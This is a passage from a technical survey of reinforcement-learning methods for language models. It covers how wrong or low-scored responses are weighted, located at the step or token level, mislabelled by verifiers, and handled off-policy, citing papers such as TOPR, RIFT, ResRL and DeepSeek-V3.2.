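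The papers differ most on how training should begin. EAPO starts with five times as much weight on below-average responses as on above-average ones, and raises this to ten times if entropy halves. FADE weights the two groups equally until entropy has halved. Zhu and colleagues suggest the opposite order to FADE's, with penalty-only training as a possible warm-up before ordinary reinforcement learning, but they did not test this.

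Training length probably explains part of the difference. Zhu and colleagues saw performance decline under penalty-only training after hundreds of updates, whereas Decugis and colleagues trained for tens of thousands of steps, long enough for early gains to disappear. The starting models may matter too, because penalties rely on the model already favouring good answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved most MATH problems before training, while the 7B programming model failed about 70% of the time.

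Penalties on a mathematics problem stop once the model always solves it, but on open-ended questions they can continue however good the answers become. This happens when responses are judged against their group's average, because some response falls below it unless all the scores are equal. The continuing penalties could explain why a weight of 5 on below-average responses made late training unstable.

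These explanations remain largely untested because the experiments changed the task, the model and the length of training together. The 0.1 : 1 row in the last table is the closest to a direct check, since it applies the ratio from Weighted-REINFORCE to medical questions. That ratio beat GRPO in all three columns, by 0.006, 0.015 and 0.011. The milder two-to-one ratio in AsymGRPO gave no consistent gain on programming problems, but no one has yet tried it there with a model that starts out solving most of the problems.

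## Locating the error in a low-scored response

The methods so far give a whole response one weight and apply it to every token. Most wrong solutions contain correct work, so the penalty also falls on reasoning that the developer wants to keep. Suppose a teacher buys 6 packs of 8 pencils at 0.25 dollars a pencil, gets a 25% discount and pays with a 20-dollar note. Asked how much change she gets, a model writes:

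1. 6 × 8 = 48 pencils.
2. 48 × 0.25 = 12 dollars.
3. 25% of 12 is 3 dollars.
4. The discounted price is 12 + 3 = 15 dollars.
5. The change is 20 − 15 = 5 dollars.

The only error is in step 4, which adds the discount instead of subtracting it. The arithmetic in step 5 is correct but uses the wrong price from step 4. If two of the eight responses to this problem are correct, GRPO gives every token in this response a weight of −0.58, including those in "6 × 8 = 48".

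Correct responses that contain the same steps offset some of this. If all eight responses begin with step 1, the two positive weights of 1.73 exactly cancel the six negative ones. But suppose one of the correct responses skips step 3 and takes 75% of the price directly, while the other seven calculate the discount first. Step 3 then gets a total weight of about −1.7, and the model learns to avoid a valid method because of a mistake that usually comes one step later. This mainly harms steps like step 3, where the model could easily have chosen differently, because penalties barely change near-certain tokens.

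### Estimating the value of each step

*RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning* (Setlur, Garg and colleagues, 2024) is an early account of how to penalise single steps. GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote new problems and solutions modelled on GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH. Setlur and colleagues fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter models on these solutions, then had the fine-tuned models attempt each problem 100 times and trained on up to four of the models' own correct solutions per problem.

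Training on the model's own solutions worked as well as training on twice as many problems with solutions from the stronger models. Even with only one solution per problem, the model's own solutions worked better than a stronger model's, probably because a model more easily fits text close to its own output.

Adding more correct solutions to the same problems eventually stopped helping, and on GSM8K it lowered accuracy. A solution with a correct final answer can still contain bad steps. In one problem, Betty is saving for a 100-dollar wallet, and a solution that reaches the right answer states along the way that she needs 100 × 2 = 200 dollars. A model trained to imitate that solution also learns to write the useless step. When Setlur and colleagues inserted such steps into correct solutions, the model trained on them did worse than one trained only on the stronger models' solutions.

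To find the step where a wrong solution fails, they cut the solution off after each step and let the fine-tuned model finish it several times. If a single continuation reaches the right answer with probability q, the value of the step is the chance that at least one of five does:

value = 1 − (1 − q)⁵

The step's advantage is its value minus the previous step's value. The table applies this to the pencil problem with invented values of q.

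| Point in the solution | q | Value | Advantage | Weight under GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before step 1 | 25% | 0.76 | | |
| After step 1 | 25% | 0.76 | 0 | −0.58 |
| After step 2 | 30% | 0.83 | +0.07 | −0.58 |
| After step 3 | 35% | 0.88 | +0.05 | −0.58 |
| After step 4 | 0% | 0 | −0.88 | −0.58 |
| After step 5 | 0% | 0 | 0 | −0.58 |

Setlur and colleagues cut off each wrong solution after the first step with the lowest value, here step 4. They run DPO with a correct solution as the preferred response and the shortened one as the dispreferred response, a scheme they take from Hwang and colleagues earlier in 2024. This removes step 5 from the dispreferred response but leaves steps 1 to 3 in it. In the idealised version, the two responses share those steps word for word and differ only in the next one, so the shared steps cancel out of the DPO loss.

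Setlur and colleagues prove that this idealised version has the same optimum as likelihood training that weights each step by exp(A / β), where A is the step's advantage. This is reward-weighted regression applied to steps instead of responses. With β at 0.1, step 4 would get a weight of about 0.00015, compared with 1 for step 5. Strong enough down-weighting of individual steps can therefore reach the same policy as a penalty.

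DPO on whole responses did no better than the first round of fine-tuning, and its results worsened as the number of problems grew. It raises the probability of every step in the correct solution, including useless ones, and lowers the probability of every step in the wrong solution, including sound ones. Pairing the responses that differed most in wording helped somewhat, but still did worse than cutting solutions off at the error.

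### The eight-fold figure

Setlur and colleagues report that fine-tuning on the stronger models' solutions alone would need eight times as many problems to reach the same accuracy as per-step DPO. Training on the model's own correct solutions already doubled data efficiency, so the wrong solutions account for roughly another factor of four.

The effect on accuracy is smaller than this suggests, because adding data reduced errors slowly. The error rate was proportional to D^−0.15 on GSM8K and D^−0.05 on MATH, where D is the number of problems. Eight times the data therefore lowers the error rate by about 27% on GSM8K and 10% on MATH, so a 50% error rate on MATH would fall to about 45%.

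The figure is also based on the number of problems and excludes computation. Setlur and colleagues scored the steps of eight wrong solutions per problem. With five steps per solution and five continuations per step, this requires 200 extra samples per problem.

The estimates also depend on the model that writes the continuations. On a small path-finding task, per-step DPO greatly reduced errors when it started from a lightly fine-tuned model. It did not help a model that had memorised its training examples, because nearly all of its continuations reached the right answer and no step looked worse than the others.

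### Sparing tokens that resemble correct responses

Estimating step values takes more computation in online reinforcement learning, because the developer would have to estimate them again as the policy changes. In *ResRL*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead compute a weight for each token from hidden embeddings, which takes one pass of the model and no extra samples.

Their target is likelihood displacement within GRPO, where penalties on wrong responses keep correct ones from gaining probability, much as dispreferred responses do in DPO. For a token that the model predicts from a hidden embedding x, let δ be the vector of predicted probabilities minus 1 for the token that actually came next. The overlap between the output-layer gradients of two tokens is then

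(δ₁ · δ₂) × (x₁ · x₂)

Penalising a token in a wrong response also makes a token in a correct response less likely if the overlap between the two tokens is positive.

ResRL finds the 64 directions that explain most of the variation among token embeddings in the correct responses to a problem. For each token in a wrong response, it measures the residual, which is the part of the embedding that lies outside those directions. The penalty on the token rises with the size of the residual, from a set minimum to the full amount. Suppose embeddings have two numbers and the correct responses vary only in the first. A token at (3, 1) has a squared residual of 1, and a token at (1, 3) has one of 9. If these are the smallest and largest squared residuals and the minimum weight is 0.2, the first token gets a fifth of the penalty and the second gets all of it.

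Correct responses get a weight of 0.1, as in Weighted-REINFORCE, which is therefore the fairest baseline. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.1 | 42.9 | 45.1 |
| GRPO | 35.9 | 53.1 | 56.2 |
| Weighted-REINFORCE | 47.5 | 52.1 | 61.9 |
| ResRL | 48.6 | 57.0 | 64.7 |

The paper's headline gain of 9.4% is relative and corresponds to 4.9 points on the 4B model. The gain was 1.1 points at 1.7B and 2.8 at 8B. The benchmarks behind the gain also differed by model size. On AIME 2024, ResRL scored 6.7 points higher than Weighted-REINFORCE at 4B but 4.6 points lower at 8B.

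ResRL uses only the embeddings and leaves out the δ factor, which is a weakness. Suppose a correct solution to the pencil problem has the same text as the wrong one until step 4, where the correct solution writes a minus sign and the wrong one writes a plus. The model predicts both signs from the same embedding, so ResRL could give the smallest penalty to the plus sign, which is the actual error. If the plus has a probability of 60% and the minus 40%, the product of the δ vectors is −0.48, so penalising the plus would make the minus more likely. Sampled solutions rarely match word for word for long, so it is unclear how often this matters.

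### Penalising only at uncertain tokens

Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, use the model's uncertainty to choose tokens. They first compared base models with versions that other groups had trained with reinforcement learning. Given the same text, the base and trained models ranked different next tokens highest at only 1% to 4% of positions. At those positions, the base model's entropy was roughly 8 to 13 times higher than elsewhere, and the trained model's top-ranked token was typically the base model's second-ranked token.

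Replacing the base model's token at every disagreement necessarily reproduced the trained model's accuracy exactly, because with deterministic decoding the corrected text is what the trained model would have written. Replacing tokens only where the base model's entropy was above a threshold was a more informative test. This matched the trained model's accuracy in one of four pairs and recovered much of the trained model's advantage in the others.

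The ReasonMaxxer method samples 20 responses to each of 150 problems from the base model and keeps 50 problems that have both correct and wrong answers. It computes each response's advantage as GRPO does, but applies it only to high-entropy tokens. At all other positions, the loss keeps the model close to its original predictions. Training makes one pass over these 1,000 responses and changes only a small set of added parameters. The table gives average accuracy on six benchmarks and costs, which are mostly estimates for the two reinforcement learning baselines.

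| Training | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B | Cost at 7B, US dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.2 | 35.1 | 35.3 | |
| SimpleRL-Zoo (GRPO) | 28.7 | 41.0 | 40.9 | 600 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero (PPO) | 24.6 | 48.5 | 43.6 | 6,300 |
| ReasonMaxxer | 28.2 | 47.2 | 44.0 | 5 |

Akgül and colleagues also trained the 1.5B model on only the correct responses. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 29.8% to 39.8%, compared with 50.2% when training also penalised the wrong ones. Both versions used a single draw of responses, so fresh sampling cannot explain the gap, although it could in Chaudhry's counting experiment. But dropping the penalties halves the total weight in the loss, so less training may explain part of the gap.

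A model's uncertainty is only a rough guide to where its error lies. In the pencil problem, the model may be unsure whether to calculate the discount or take 75% of the price. Either method works, but ReasonMaxxer would then penalise the choice as heavily as the error. If the model is fully confident when it adds the discount instead of subtracting it, ReasonMaxxer won't penalise the error.

### Training a model to write plausible mistakes

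A developer can also change the wrong response itself instead of how its parts are weighted. If a wrong solution is well formatted and coherent apart from its error, the model has fewer other differences to learn from when that solution is compared with a correct one. Di, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to write such solutions.

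Di and colleagues used GRPO with the usual reward reversed. A correctly formatted response with a wrong answer received 1 plus bonuses for convincing reasoning, a correct answer received only a small bonus, and broken formatting received −1. The formatting rule prevented the model from producing "wrong" answers by leaving the answer out. They then ran DPO on models already trained with reinforcement learning, using the model's own correct solutions as the preferred responses. The table gives averages over seven benchmarks.

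| Dispreferred responses | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 39.43 | 32.14 | 24.53 |
| Ordinary wrong samples | 38.86 | 28.28 | 24.01 |
| Plausible wrong solutions | 39.89 | 32.69 | 24.77 |

Training on ordinary wrong samples made all three models worse, while training on plausible ones improved them by about half a point at most. The abstract reports an average improvement of 2.03% over RL-trained models, but that figure matches the improvement over a model with extra fine-tuning on wrong solutions (37.86). The plausible solutions mostly contained false facts or misapplied theorems, while the ordinary ones mostly contained faulty logic. The results therefore support avoiding easily spotted negatives more strongly than they support generating plausible ones.

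### Correct responses that score badly

Some low-scored responses contain no error to locate. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found that rule-based verifiers for mathematics marked an average of 14% of correct responses as wrong. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025), a rule-based checker wrongly rejected 52 of 500 responses and wrongly accepted none. One rejected answer was 0.028672, which equals the fraction in the answer key, 448/15625.

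The error rate among rejected responses can be much higher. Xu, Li and colleagues (*TinyV*, 2025) had two language models recheck 226,000 responses that a widely used verifier had marked wrong. The two models agreed that 38.5% were correct, and a manual check of 200 of these found that the models were wrong about only one.

The effect of such a mistake under GRPO depends on the other responses in the group. The table shows the weight on one correct response in a group of eight when the verifier accepts it and when the verifier rejects it, with every other response scored correctly.

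| Correct responses in the group | Weight if accepted | Weight if rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | 0 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −0.77 |
| 8 | 0 | −2.65 |

On the hardest problems, where the verifier marks every response wrong, GRPO discards the whole group, including any correct response marked wrong by mistake. Early in one of Xu, Li and colleagues' training runs, the verifier found no correct response to 50% of the problems, while the language-model judges found none for only 35%. GRPO penalises a correct response marked wrong most heavily on problems that the model has already mastered, where rejection sampling would lose one of eight good examples.

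Random mistakes partly average out. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, give the remaining signal as

J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

where ρ⁺ is the share of wrong responses that the verifier accepts and ρ⁻ the share of correct ones that it rejects. If it rejects 14% of correct responses and accepts no wrong ones, J is 0.86, so learning slows but keeps its direction. With on-policy responses, this holds on average for discarding and penalising alike, though later samples have to undo each mistaken penalty.

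Wrongly accepting responses seems worse than wrongly rejecting them. Gupta and Joshi cite one set of code-generation experiments in which models scored 20.8 when no responses were wrongly accepted or rejected. With J at 0.3, models scored 16.0 when most mistakes were wrong rejections and 14.6 when most were wrong acceptances.

A checker's systematic mistakes do not average out under either treatment. If a checker always rejects decimals, the model learns to write fractions, which is harmless. In another experiment in the survey, a model learned to answer in Chinese because the checker rejected English.

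With a fixed set of preference pairs, no later sample can undo a mistaken penalty. In an ablation that gives some idea of the possible damage, Di and colleagues removed the requirement that the generated solutions be wrong, so correct solutions could appear as dispreferred responses. DPO on these pairs lowered the 7B model's average on five mathematics benchmarks from 33.3 before training to 27.0, whereas the full method raised it to 34.5. They do not report the share of correct solutions among the dispreferred ones, so the damage per mistake is unknown.

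Discarding every low-scored response avoids this harm but also gives up the useful penalties, which added about ten points in Akgül and colleagues' ablation. No experiments seem to compare discarding and penalising the same mislabelled responses. The closest evidence concerns responses that hit the length limit, which are scored as wrong even if their reasoning was sound. Gupta and Joshi report that leaving these responses out of the loss helps when the limit is short but not when it is long.

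Rechecking is often better than either. Xu, Li and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to review only the responses that the verifier rejects, which added about 6% to training time. Average accuracy rose from 51.8% to 54.5% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 57.2% to 60.0% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. For Qwen2.5-7B, nearly all of the gain came from one of the four benchmarks, which consists of answers that are hard to verify.

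Step-level credit depends on the same answer checks. If the verifier wrongly rejects 14% of correct continuations at random, the value of step 3 in the pencil problem falls from 0.88 to 0.83, and step 4 still stands out. If it always rejects the correct answer because of how the model writes it, every step has a value of zero, and Setlur and colleagues' rule identifies step 1 as the error.

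## Penalising responses the model no longer produces

Training can damage a model if it keeps penalising a failure that the model no longer produces, even if the failure is correctly labelled. This can happen when developers reuse stored responses, because the data still contain mistakes that the model has already unlearned.

### How one bad response can dominate a fixed dataset

Suppose an older model wrote the dataset and each response has a reward of +1 or −1. The naive off-policy use of Reinforce takes the reward as the weight, so training maximises

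J = Σ log π(y | x) over correct responses − Σ log π(y | x) over wrong responses

The first sum can't exceed zero, because a probability can't exceed 1, but the second can raise J without limit. Cutting a wrong response's probability from 1% to 0.1% adds 2.3 to J, and so does every further cut by a factor of ten. The optimiser can therefore keep raising J by making one bad response less and less likely, whatever happens to the correct ones.

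A small example shows the harm. The current policy gives a correct response a probability of 10%, one mistake 20% and a second mistake 70%. The dataset has one copy of the correct response, three of the first mistake and none of the second, which the older model never made. The table shows how the policy changes over several updates with a step size of 1.

| Updates | Correct response | Stored mistake | Mistake missing from the data | J |
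|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 20% | 70% | 2.5 |
| 1 | 10% | 0.5% | 89% | 13.8 |
| 2 | 6% | 0.004% | 94% | 27.5 |
| 5 | 0.5% | Under 0.0001% | 99.5% | 69.2 |

The first update reduces the probability of the stored mistake almost to zero. Each later update still lowers that mistake's logit by about 3, and through the squeezing effect this mainly raises the probability of the most likely remaining response, which is the other mistake. J rises throughout, while the probability of the correct response falls almost to zero.

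Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025), in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, point out that fresh sampling avoids this problem, because a response with a tiny probability p is rarely sampled. The average push on its logit is again p(1 − p), which shrinks towards zero as p does. In a fixed dataset, the response keeps appearing at its original rate. Fresh samples would also have contained the second mistake in the example, so training would have penalised that one too.

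### Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE

Le Roux and colleagues' method, TOPR, makes stored failures fade as fresh ones would. Let μ be the model that wrote the data. The weights are

correct response: R

wrong response: R · min(π(y | x) / μ(y | x), 1)

Correct responses keep their full weight, as in supervised fine-tuning. Wrong ones are weighted by the importance ratio, capped at 1. The next table compares four ways of training by the average downward push each puts on the logit of a bad response that made up 20% of the older model's output. Each response is modelled as a single choice.

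| Current probability | Importance ratio | Naive Reinforce | PPO | TOPR | Fresh sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| 20% | 1 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 2% | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 0.2% | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.002 | 0.002 |

At ratios of 1 or less, TOPR applies the same average penalty as fresh sampling. Above 1, the cap stops a single failure with a very large ratio from dominating the update. With its usual clipping range, PPO drops the penalty once the ratio falls below 0.8, so it can't use the stored data to make a failure much less likely than that. Le Roux and colleagues prove that letting the weight on failures fall to zero puts an upper limit on the objective. Any minimum weight above zero removes that limit.

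They leave the ratio off correct responses for a different reason. If the policy rarely writes a good response, the ratio for that response is close to zero, and multiplying by it would make the model learn the response very slowly.

Applied to the three-response example, the methods end up far apart after five updates:

| Training | Correct response | Stored mistake | Mistake missing from the data |
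|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Reinforce | 0.5% | Under 0.0001% | 99.5% |
| Correct response only | 84% | 7% | 9% |
| TOPR | 88% | 2% | 10% |

TOPR removes more of the stored mistake than positive-only training does, but slightly less of the mistake that the data don't contain.

The ratio for a whole response is the product of the ratios for its tokens, so it can fall quickly. If each token in a 200-token failure becomes 2% less likely, the ratio drops to about 0.02 and the penalty almost vanishes. Le Roux and colleagues limited responses to 512 tokens. With much longer reasoning, TOPR might discard most failures soon after training starts.

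### Results on GSM8K and MATH

Le Roux and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on its own stored responses, 16 for each of the 7,473 training problems in GSM8K and 32 for each of the 7,500 in MATH. Each run made one pass over the data, with no baseline and no penalty for moving away from a reference model. They present the main comparison as learning curves and give few exact scores.

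| Training | Result on GSM8K |
|---|---|
| Naive Reinforce | Improves at first, then collapses, with most responses lacking a readable final answer |
| PPO | Makes little progress, as most responses soon leave the clipping range |
| DPO | Improves, but stays well below TOPR |
| Correct responses only | Trains stably, but stays substantially below TOPR |
| TOPR | Highest accuracy |

On MATH, TOPR almost doubled the starting model's single-attempt accuracy and again beat training on correct responses alone. On GSM8K, training on incorrect responses helped most on problems for which the model had found few or no correct solutions.

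This comparison puts naive Reinforce and PPO at a disadvantage, because developers usually run naive Reinforce with a baseline or a penalty for moving away from the reference model, and PPO is designed to get new samples after a few updates. Le Roux and colleagues argue that such safeguards work by partly ignoring the failures, which limits how much a model can learn before it needs new data.

Ordinary, uncapped importance ratios matched TOPR's accuracy in the standard setting, where only about a third of the responses were wrong. When Le Roux and colleagues raised the share of wrong responses to 60% and relaxed the limit on the size of each update, TOPR still improved on the starting model. With uncapped ratios, the share of invalid responses rose from 12% before training to 31% by the end.

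### How the baseline changes the share of failures

With on-policy data, a baseline affects only the noise. With stored data it also changes how much the failures count, even though the dataset stays the same. Subtracting a baseline c from rewards of +1 and −1 gives each correct response a weight of 1 − c and each wrong one a weight of −(1 + c). If a share p of the responses is correct, correct responses carry this share of the total weight:

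effective share = p(1 − c) / [1 + (1 − 2p)c]

| Baseline c | Effective share if 10% are correct | Effective share if 50% are correct |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 100% | 100% |
| −0.8 | 50% | 90% |
| 0 | 10% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 3% | 20% |
| 0.8 | 1% | 10% |

A baseline of −1 discards the failures. Using the average reward as the baseline, as GRPO does, always gives an effective share of 50%, because the average is −0.8 in the first column and 0 in the second.

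TOPR worked best on both GSM8K and MATH when the effective share of correct responses was about 10–20%, which means that incorrect responses started with four to nine times as much total weight as correct ones. On GSM8K, this held whether 10% or 50% of the stored responses were actually correct. Accuracy fell markedly when the effective share rose above 50%.

Choosing the responses to reach the desired balance worked slightly better than adjusting the baseline. Le Roux and colleagues sampled 64 responses per problem, kept only the first correct one and filled the rest of the dataset with random failures. Over several rounds of sampling and training, this method reached 79.6% on GSM8K, compared with 75.4% for ordinary sampling. It helped less in the early rounds on MATH, where correct responses were scarce.

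Some of the benefit may come from the choice of problems. Difficult problems produce most of the failures, so a lower share of correct responses also gives those problems more weight.

### The case for a lower baseline

Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025) argue in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* that a model has less to learn from another model's failures, since it might never have made those mistakes. They recommend giving those failures less weight. Their method, AsymRE, uses no importance ratio and weights every stored response by r − V, where r is the reward and V is an adjustable baseline.

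For a policy that can set the probability of each response independently, they work out where training ends. Let V̄ be the average reward in the data. If V is below V̄, the final policy is

π(y) = max(0, μ(y) · (r(y) − V) − τ) / (V̄ − V)

where τ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the older model wrote two correct responses, A and B, with probabilities of 30% and 20%, and a wrong response, C, with 50%. The rewards are 1 and 0, so V̄ is 0.5.

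| Baseline V | A (correct) | B (correct) | C (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 45% | 30% | 25% |
| 0 | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 68% | 33% | 0% |
| 0.4 | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| 0.45 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

With V at −0.5, the failure has a positive weight and training imitates it. With V at 0, training uses only the correct responses. Higher values penalise C, but they also suppress B, a correct response that was merely less common than A. At V̄ and above, the policy generally collapses onto a single response, and above V̄ its expected reward can fall below that of the data.

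This matters more when rewards differ in size than when one response is as good as another, because with unequal rewards the policy may eliminate the best response before it becomes common. Arnal and colleagues prove that repeated rounds reach the highest possible reward only if V stays below some threshold. A very low V is safe but slow, and V should be lower the longer training runs between data refreshes. They also tested the idea on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, and conclude that a conservatively low baseline is the right choice for off-policy training.

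Lowering the baseline has a simple interpretation. If r̄ is the average reward and the baseline is r̄ − β, each response's weight becomes

r − (r̄ − β) = (r − r̄) + β

The extra β is the same for every response, good or bad, so it amounts to supervised fine-tuning on the whole dataset. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) describes it as a term that imitates the older policy. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) adds that it keeps the policy close to responses the data cover. In the first example, this kind of term would have counteracted the drift towards the mistake that the dataset never contained.

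The two recommendations are compatible because only TOPR uses an importance ratio. The ratio shrinks each penalty as the model becomes less likely to produce the penalised response, so TOPR can start with heavy penalties. AsymRE's penalties keep their full strength, so it needs a low baseline to keep them from dominating training.

### Penalising the probability instead of its logarithm

Both of TOPR's weights are easy to compute, but the one on failures requires the older model's probability for each response. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RIFT* (Reward-Informed Fine-Tuning), avoid this by changing the loss on failures:

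correct response: −r · log π(y | x)

wrong response: −r · π(y | x)

Here r is negative for a wrong response, so minimising its loss lowers π. The loss can't fall below r, because π can't exceed 1 or drop below 0. The penalty also fades, since

∇π = π · ∇ log π

When a failure's probability falls from 20% to 2%, the factor multiplying ∇ log π falls by the same ratio. The penalty in unlikelihood training, which Korbak and colleagues used on toxic text, also shrinks in proportion to the probability.

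Liu and colleagues justify the change by proving that the gradient of the ordinary log loss with respect to the probability grows to infinity as the probability approaches zero. But the optimiser changes logits, and the gradient with respect to a logit is never larger than the weight, so the "explosion" in their proof overstates what happens in a single update. The log loss causes trouble because it keeps pushing the logit down even when the probability is already close to zero.

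RIFT's formula multiplies the penalty on a failed response by the probability of the whole response, which is tiny for any long text. If a 200-token solution has an average token probability of 90%, its total probability is less than one in a billion. Taken literally, the formula would barely penalise long failures, and RIFT would be close to rejection sampling. TOPR avoids this by dividing by μ, so every stored failure has a ratio of 1 at the start, whatever its length.

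The reported results nevertheless favour it. Liu and colleagues sampled eight responses to each of 3,000 MATH problems and gave correct ones a reward of +1 and wrong ones −0.2. The table shows accuracy averaged over seven mathematics benchmarks and eight responses per problem.

| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen3-1.7B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 29.0 | 29.5 | 43.0 |
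| Rejection sampling | 25.6 | 45.8 | 42.4 | 37.9 |
| DPO | 31.0 | 40.7 | 41.6 | 42.8 |
| RIFT | 37.0 | 48.7 | 44.3 | 44.0 |

RIFT beat rejection sampling by 1.9 to 11.4 points. On a second dataset, the gains for the two Qwen2.5-Math models were 1.8 and 3.4 points. On the smallest model, RIFT used about 20 gigabytes of memory, compared with 43 for DPO, which has to load a reference model. A reported gain of 19.1 points over rejection sampling at pass@8 looks like an error, because the rejection-sampling scores repeat another model's scores on a different measure.

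Neither baseline was closely matched to RIFT. Rejection sampling used a learning rate five times RIFT's and different training software. It made the distilled model worse even though it trained only on that model's own correct responses, which suggests the learning rate was too high. For DPO, Liu and colleagues paired each response with the dataset's reference solution and labelled the response as preferred whenever it was correct. Since about two-thirds of the 1.5B model's responses were correct, DPO penalised a correct reference solution in most of that model's pairs.

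Liu and colleagues set the reward for failures to −0.2, −0.5 and −0.8, and the average stayed between 36.8 and 37.5, with a standard deviation of more than a point. They call this robustness, but the results would also be similar if the penalty had little effect. A run with the reward for failures set to zero and nothing else changed would have shown whether the penalty had an effect.

### Stale failures in asynchronous training

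Stored datasets are an extreme case, but asynchronous training, which runs generation and updates on separate machines, constantly creates a milder version. Importance ratios can correct for the delay, but the system then has to record the old probability of every token and match it to the right version of the model. *ASymPO* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) proposes two methods that need only the current model's probabilities.

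GRPO's advantages add up to zero within a group. Without an importance ratio, the loss is the average of A · S, where A is a response's advantage and S is its average negative log-probability per token under the current model. An old failed response that the model has since learned to avoid has a large S, so the negative terms in the loss can outweigh the positive ones even though the advantages balance.

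The simpler method, SPO, multiplies every negative advantage by 0.2. On fresh responses, the opposite weighting often worked best, with failures counting up to ten times as much as successes. ASymPO instead divides each response's loss by its own S, and treats the divisor as a constant when computing the gradient. The table shows the push on each token's logit for an advantage of −1, assuming all tokens in the response have the same probability.

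| Token probability | S | No scaling | SPO | ASymPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 74% | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.86 |
| 5% | 3.0 | 0.95 | 0.19 | 0.32 |
| 0.1% | 6.9 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.14 |

Without scaling, training pushes hardest against the failure that the model has almost stopped writing. ASymPO reverses this order, but its penalty fades far more slowly than TOPR's as a response becomes less likely. Dividing by S gives the same gradient as replacing S with log S, which still grows without limit, but very slowly. The scaling also applies to correct responses, so training doesn't weaken on those the model already writes confidently, which could make its responses less varied.

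Liu, Yao and colleagues trained three models asynchronously on 4,000 MATH problems. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Training | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen3-4B-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ratio and no scaling | Collapsed | Collapsed | Collapsed |
| GRPO, with importance ratios | 37.5 | 30.8 | 45.5 |
| SPO | 36.4 | 29.6 | 45.5 |
| ASymPO | 37.0 | 31.7 | 45.1 |

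The collapses are the clearest result. GPG, another method without importance ratios, also collapsed on all three models, and a fixed reduction in the weight on failures was enough to prevent collapse. ASymPO's adaptive scaling added little beyond that fixed reduction. Its lead over GRPO on Llama comes entirely from AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems. ASymPO's main advantage is therefore that it simplifies the training system with little loss of accuracy. Liu, Yao and colleagues caution that it can't fully correct for responses from a very different model, since it never compares the two models' probabilities.

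### Masking stale failures in DeepSeek-V3.2

DeepSeek-AI has adopted a blunter rule, described in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), its technical report on the open model of that name. It ran reinforcement learning with GRPO on a budget of more than 10% of the cost of pretraining. Some of the responses were off-policy because it reused each batch for several updates and ran separate software for generation.

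The developers leave a response out of the policy update if it meets both of these conditions:

A < 0

average over tokens of log(π_old / π) > δ

Here π_old is the probability that the generating software recorded, and δ is a threshold. A failure close to what the current model would write keeps its ordinary penalty, and one too far from it gets a weight of zero. Successes stay in training however stale they are. According to the report, this is because a model learns most from its own mistakes, whereas failures far from its current behaviour can mislead or destabilise it.

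Because the rule averages over tokens, it keeps penalising long responses at full strength when TOPR would have nearly stopped. Suppose the log-probability of each token in a 1,000-token failure has fallen by 0.01. The average fall is also 0.01, so a rule with a threshold of 0.1 would still apply the full penalty. TOPR multiplies the token ratios, which would reduce the penalty to about 0.00005 of its original size.

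GRPO's clipping doesn't make the mask redundant. For failures, it sets no upper limit on the ratio, so a token that has become five times as likely gets five times the penalty. Clipping is also applied to each token separately, even if the model would no longer write the text before it, whereas the mask removes the whole response.

The developers found that masking improved stability in some training runs that would otherwise have been unstable. This is good evidence that stale failures cause instability at scale, but it does not show how much the mask contributes to the model's accuracy.

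The developers also corrected the opposite problem in the term that keeps the policy near its reference model. When a token becomes much rarer than under the reference model, the usual estimate of this term pulls its probability back up, and the pull has no upper limit. For a token at one-hundredth of its reference probability, the pull is 99 times the term's coefficient. Multiplying the estimate by the importance ratio reduces this to about 0.05 times the coefficient, if the model that generated the response still matched the reference. The developers report that the uncorrected estimate produced noisy updates, which built up and lowered the quality of later samples.

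## Making rare harmful responses rarer

Fresh samples keep training focused on mistakes the model still makes, but they seldom include its rarest ones. One extra wrong answer in every 10,000 hardly matters in mathematics, but it matters much more if that answer is harmful and people send the model millions of requests a day.

### Why ordinary sampling misses them

Suppose a model responds harmfully to a prompt once in 10,000 attempts. If the harmful response has a reward of −5 and every other response has a reward of 2, the average reward is 1.9993. Removing the harmful response would raise the average by only 0.0007, less than a trivial improvement in the style of the other responses would raise it.

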